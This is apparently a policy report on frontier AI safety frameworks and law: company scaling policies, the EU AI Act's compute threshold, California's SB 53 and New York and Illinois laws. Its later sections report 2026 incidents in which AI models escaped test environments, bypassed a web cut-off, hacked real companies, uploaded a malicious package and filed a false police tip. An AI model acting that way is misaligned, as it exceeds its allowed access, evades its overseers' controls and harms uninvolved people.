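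OpenAI had included a similar exception in its framework the year before. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that danger. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

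The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model will explain how to build a weapon, blocking the question in ChatGPT inconveniences legitimate users and hardly slows an attacker. This reasoning could become dangerous if several companies follow it in turn. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak filters. OpenAI loosens its filters but keeps them slightly stronger, and a third company then loosens its own to match OpenAI. Each step may add little risk, but together they can remove most of the protection. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

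Anthropic has committed to making a serious effort to match any significantly better protection that a rival adopts, if Anthropic could copy it at similar cost. It won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' safety frameworks with risk management in established industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises oversight. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

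Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. These scores are low, but the researchers were comparing a few years of AI policy with decades of experience in other industries, so they also calculated a benchmark from the best score any company had earned on each criterion. A company that copied the best existing practice for every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

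The gap was widest in oversight, where the best existing practices would earn 75 percent and the median company earned 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The companies' technical rules were vague. No company reached 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, so a good score does not prove that a company behaves well, and a careful company may do more than it has written down. They also graded Anthropic before it dropped its promise to pause.

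The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies on their frameworks and many other safety practices. In the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and several other companies failed. Because the grades cover so many practices, Anthropic's does not settle whether the rewrite of its framework was an improvement. But a C+ for the company that wrote the first framework suggests that having one is far from enough to manage the risk well.

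### Can a company bind itself?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to represent the public interest. The company must publish the new version and list what has changed. These steps make it harder to weaken a rule quietly, but nobody outside Anthropic can block a revision. Some other companies do not list their changes, and Stelling and colleagues found that this makes it hard to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

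Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that the timing of a revision can matter. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, based on a doubling of the rate of progress.

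Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July. Under the July wording, a model that dramatically speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other factors slow research down and overall progress stays constant. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is difficult to define. It had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so it did not simply avoid the work, but Anthropic dropped the old threshold just as it was about to impose a requirement.

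A threshold that a company can rewrite still constrains it, but mostly in how it releases a model. It works best when the safeguards are affordable and staff have prepared them in advance, as with Anthropic's ASL-3. In that case, safety staff can cite a written rule when colleagues want to launch sooner, and the company would be embarrassed to back down. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a threshold can also help justify a few weeks' delay. Neither company is known to have abandoned a model for crossing a threshold, and Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause before ever having to keep it.

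New laws have not made these policies binding as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish separate documents to meet their legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its version in May, it explained that the Preparedness Framework still contains internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company remains free to change those practices.

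## The European Union's training-compute threshold

Some of those legal duties come from the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025 and apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

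### Which models the Act singles out

Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document how the model works. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act uses this term for large-scale dangers, for example to public health or security, that are specific to models with "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Article 3(64) and Recital 111).

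This standard is relative, so it rises whenever someone trains a better model, and it names no particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. It is also hard to apply before anyone has tested the model. Article 51 therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand of them would pass the threshold in a little over five weeks.

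Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold or after it learns that the model will pass it. A company that plans a large training run may therefore have to give notice before the model exists.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has to prove its case. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the developer can argue, for instance, that the model falls short of the most advanced ones despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

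The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include test results, autonomy, the tools a model can use and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. From six months after designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if it gives new reasons.

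The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology.

### The extra duties and the Code of Practice

A model that passes the threshold is still legal, but Article 55 requires its developer to test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. The Act exempts some open-source models from its basic paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

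The Act does not say which test results are alarming or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, gives more detail. Following the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Code's safety chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the chapter, each developer should write a safety framework with its own risk tiers. A tier is a measurable level of danger, defined mainly by what a model can do, and the developer must include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. For each tier, the developer should explain what safeguards would make the risk acceptable, with a margin for error.

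If tests place a model in a tier, the developer must apply that tier's safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

This closely resembles the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written for themselves. The main addition is a regulator, the AI Office. Signatories send it their framework and a report on each model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

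The Code also covers internal oversight, where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between typical and best practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that companies must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the controls work. Companies must also give the people with these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power.

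The main weakness is that each developer still sets its own tiers, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and have to apply different safeguards. The Commission can challenge a lax framework, but the Code contains no common capability threshold to judge it against.

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole Code by early August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the first list of signatories either. All of these companies remain subject to the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

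### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

Heim and Koessler defend compute mainly on practical grounds. Besides being known before training, it is easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms.

Compute is also loosely related to ability. As training compute increases, models' errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly, but their practical skills are less predictable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A compute figure can therefore suggest that a model will be unusually capable, but it does not show which skills the model will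 have.

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued against such thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers. Better data, new designs and further training can all make a model more capable without a matching increase in compute. How dangerous a model is also depends on how people use it and what safeguards it has. A fixed threshold may therefore burden harmless models, miss risky ones and encourage developers to stay just below it.

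One of Cohere's examples is Falcon 180B, which performed worse than Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. The numbers in the names give the models' size in billions of parameters, but training compute also depends on how much text a model trains on. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which required about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama trained on about 15 trillion, which required about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama was less than a twentieth of Falcon's size but used about a fifth of the compute, so the example still supports Hooker's point, though less strongly than a comparison of size alone would.

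There is also disagreement about which computing should count toward the threshold. The Act includes the computing used to generate artificial training data and to refine a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave out refinement because in 2024 it usually added only about 1 percent to the total, though they accept that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. That argument has weakened as developers have used more computing for refinement. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, adds that newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training total leaves out.

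### How quickly the threshold loses its meaning

Training methods improve, so developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today, then after t years it needs

10^26 ÷ 6^t.

If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year, a requirement of 10^26 operations falls to 10^25 in about 1.3 years (log 10 ÷ log 6). A model with the same ability could then be trained with compute just under the EU's threshold. Older research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found slower progress, equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, the tenfold fall takes about two and a half years. Both estimates are averages, and progress on a particular dangerous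 skill could be faster or slower.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year, an ability that needed 10^25 FLOP when the Act was adopted in June 2024 would need only about 1.1 × 10^23 by December 2026, two and a half years later. That is close to the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all.

There are arguments for both lowering and raising the EU's threshold. A given ability takes less compute to reach over time, so small models with dangerous skills can fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the leading developers keep using more compute, and Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. More and more models therefore pass 10^25 FLOP without meeting the Act's definition, which covers only models among the most advanced.

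Which error matters more depends on the purpose of the tier. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the tier is meant to identify the most advanced models, whose abilities people understand least, but it should fall as training becomes more efficient if the tier is meant to identify every model that could help someone cause a disaster. The definition of high-impact capabilities fits the first purpose. A developer might therefore rebut the presumption by showing that its model trails the leading ones, even if it is as dangerous as the leading models of two years earlier.

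Governments have mostly pushed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the figure outdated. In April, tens of models were expected to pass it within months, but the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Act's threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026, a tenth of the one used in American state laws.

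Defenders of compute thresholds reply that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, not to decide what developers may do with them. Heim and Koessler call compute an "initial filter" and would base the safeguards on test results. On this view, catching a harmless model is a tolerable mistake because its developer only has to do some testing and paperwork.

The Act largely follows this approach, since compute brings a model into the tier and the developer's risk assessment determines most of what follows. The reply is convincing about harmless models that the filter catches, but much less so about dangerous models that it misses, because those might never be examined. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only if officials notice them.

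### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. The AI Office held technical discussions with developers and treated signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

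The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for AI systems in sensitive uses until December 2027 or August 2028. But the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation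 that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

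Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, giving the Commission its first difficult case. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating both companies. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal cases could open that month or in January, according to Faisal (2026), *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

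However, the Act may not cover what happened. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. One problem, according to Huxiu's article, is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that no duties yet applied to an unreleased model in a test.

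The Commission has some answers to the companies' argument. It requires developers to give notice as soon as they know that a model will pass the threshold, and it says that they must address risks from development as well as use. It also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service for customers. But this guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The argument is also weaker for any model that was already on the EU market when it broke out.

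### What companies have done because of the Act

The clearest candidate is access for outside testing. In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had announced an earlier version of Mythos in April and agreed in principle in June to give access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that the Commission had warned, before its powers took effect, that it would use them to get access to Mythos if needed. ENISA received the model about six weeks after the powers took effect.

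That timing suggests the threat of compulsion may have helped, but Anthropic was also under pressure from members of the European Parliament. ENISA received Astra within about a week of its release. The Commission has not said whether Anthropic would have given access anyway, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It also has not said exactly which version of Mythos ENISA received, which matters because Anthropic has released versions with different safeguards.

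Incident reporting is another possible effect. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act about its model's break-in at Hugging Face. But according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Both can be true if the notification came after the post, in which case the law produced a formal report but not the early warning a regulator would want.

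The Act may also have influenced companies' safety frameworks. xAI published its final framework six months later than it had promised in Seoul, in the month the EU duties began and shortly after it signed the Code's safety chapter, so the Act may have prompted it to publish when the pledge had not. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the Code and are carrying it out, and that it holds discussions with them to improve how they handle risk. It has published little about what the companies changed as a result.

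## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

California was the first American state to give AI companies' own safety frameworks legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had won passage of a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it gives no official the power to order safeguards or withdraw a model.

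### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained such a model or has started a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

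All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, protect certain whistleblowers and publish a short report with each new frontier model that covers matters such as the model's intended uses. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

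Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the fines. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue must still report a serious incident, but the law sets no fine if it fails to. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against using ordinary measures of company size.

### Which harms count

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as theft or murder; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A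 risk threshold combines severity and likelihood, and the law gives figures only for severity.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
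- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone comes to harm. A developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights unless harm followed, even if the model were the most capable in the world.

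### How a company's own rule becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including how it defines and tests capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies based on the results, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law itself sets no capability threshold. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

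A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined. If a company writes that it will not release a model with a certain ability until it has certain safeguards, the attorney general can sue it for breaking that commitment. The state would have to show that the model had the ability and that the safeguards were missing.

In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. If this happened under SB 53, xAI could have to defend that interpretation in court, provided that the company and the model were both large enough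 for the law to cover.

A company can also change the rule without anyone's approval. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the statute does not stop it from acting on the new version before publishing it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, complained that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, argues that this rating called for safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but on page 29 it acknowledged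 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

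OpenAI's inability to measure long-range autonomy is an awkward defence for leaving safeguards out, given that the company had applied biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent the year before because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. However, a company can fairly expect a rule to be clear before the state fines it for a breach. The main account of the affair also comes from the organisation that complained.

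OpenAI's sincerity might not protect it in court. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. No court has considered this question in OpenAI's case, and no official action over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a second complaint from the Midas Project in September. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. Large developers must publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks by the time they release a frontier model. This allegation should therefore be easier to check, since anyone can see whether a summary has appeared.

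### What companies did differently

The leading American developers had already published their first frameworks when Newsom signed SB 53, and no large American developer is known to have published its first because of the law. The legislature noted in the statute that the major developers treated such frameworks as best practice.

Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish a compliance document alongside their own policies, which is the clearest response to the law. Anthropic issued its version, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before the law took effect. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic almost certainly wrote the document because of the law, since its purpose is compliance. But the document also reveals an unwelcome incentive, because companies have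 reason to promise less where they can be fined for breaking a promise.

Companies may struggle to keep their stronger promises out of court. The statute defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one, whatever Anthropic calls it. A company that announces a safeguard in its voluntary policy but does not apply it might also break the rule against misleading statements.

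Companies also have a say in when an updated model needs new disclosures, because the law requires them for a "substantially modified" frontier model and each company's framework describes how it decides what qualifies. In its framework, Google promised a new evaluation after "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluation applied, and later said that it had done additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

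The law may have changed more in ways the public cannot see. Companies send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal use of their models, and these are exempt from California's public records law. The summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, which an ordinary system card might never cover.

The whistleblower rules could also reveal hidden problems, but they protect few people. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and report back each month on what they have done about a complaint. But "covered employee" means only someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported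 in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but that helps less when the danger they have noticed doesn't involve breaking a law.

### Break-ins that the incident duty missed

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

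This follows from the definitions. No deaths or injuries are known, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only under the deception criterion. An OpenAI model had bypassed a mechanism meant to cut it off from the web, which arguably subverted a control. But bypassing a barrier is different from deceiving the developer, and the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

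Anthropic disclosed four further cases between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. On Anthropic's account, none of the four cases meets the deception test, and without deaths, injuries or enormous damage they do not meet the others. The finding does not cover a separate incident that British government testers reported.

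Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reported the incidents in August and September. Neither incident appears to have caused a death or an injury, so Meta and Google would probably have to report them only if the models had deceived their developers.

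In a smaller case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so even for a reportable event, it does not limit how long detection takes.

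The duty to report incidents therefore fits poorly with the law's purpose of giving officials evidence about AI risks. The 2026 break-ins were warnings that did relatively little harm, and events like them are far more common than disasters. California's government now refers to dozens of such incidents. No report to the state under SB 53 is publicly known, but reports are confidential, so some may exist. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027.

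After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

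Attorney General Rob Bonta, who did not need an incident report to act, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued OpenAI, blaming the hack on the company's lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

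### Frontier models below the compute threshold

The compute threshold may leave an even larger gap than the definition of an incident. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of the training compute had typically been too high.

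SB 53's method of counting operations does not close the gap. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful results) or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make the modified model a frontier model under the law.

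Anthropic clarified on social media that Kaplan's figure includes the later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If the figure had left that training out, many Claude models might still have passed 10^26. The post also quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases its models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Anthropic almost certainly remains covered, because one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" implies that some models exceeded it. One commenter on the post guessed that the Mythos and Fable models did. But SB 53's main duties apply only to models above the threshold. A developer's framework has to cover only those models, and the publication duty applies only when the developer releases one. If a model below the threshold caused a catastrophe, SB 53 would encourage but not require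 its developer to report the incident.

The whistleblower chapter is broader. It covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, so it could protect a safety researcher at Anthropic who reports a danger that the company has no duty to disclose.

The law would not apply at all to a rival that reached the same abilities with similar efficiency and never planned a larger training run. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, could widen the gap because California's definition, unlike the EU's, does not mention the computing used to generate artificial training data.

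As with the EU's threshold, the problem will grow as training becomes more efficient, but the legislature expected the definitions to become outdated. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A compute threshold makes it fairly easy for companies to tell, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders would struggle to verify it, because even informed outsiders had overestimated the figures.

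Lawmakers could lower the threshold. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, objected in November to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that it was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and could impose costs on smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, because Anthropic used less than ten times the proposed amount for most of its 2026 models. The concern about smaller developers remains, but California could avoid it by keeping its current threshold for companies and applying the duties to every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer releases.

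### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and both take effect at the start of 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, the same as California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York has also opened a register of large frontier developers, which SB 53 does not provide for, so officials can at least see which companies believe the law covers them.

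The shorter deadline matters most when an incident is still unfolding. A state that learns of a runaway model after three days may still be able to warn other targets, while after 15 days it may only be able to investigate. But neither deadline applies to events outside the law's definition of an incident, and that gap was California's main problem in 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement, according to a California Assembly analysis.

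An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records, which the Midas Project lacked, could have examined the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. But the value of an audit depends on the rules the auditor applies. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it had complied, because Anthropic wrote a framework that is easy to comply with. If Illinois auditors mainly check whether companies follow the frameworks those companies wrote, they will find violations but do little to show whether the commitments themselves are too weak.

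### Who should write the rules

The three laws share a basic design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws. The main disagreement is over how much further governments should go.

*Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the design. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that relying on disclosure and incident reports leaves room for experiment and gathers the information the state needs to write better rules later. That argument is strongest where nobody yet knows the right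 safeguard, but weaker on incident reporting, because the law misses most of the known break-ins and so will not gather much information about them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also supports the approach but puts more weight on checking. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step that trusts companies to design their own risk management while enabling governments to verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Singer, the lead writer, also helped write the 2025 California report that first outlined this approach, so he is partly judging his own advice. The statute requires neither an audit nor an outside test, and its first year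 supports the recommendations better than the claim that California can already verify much.

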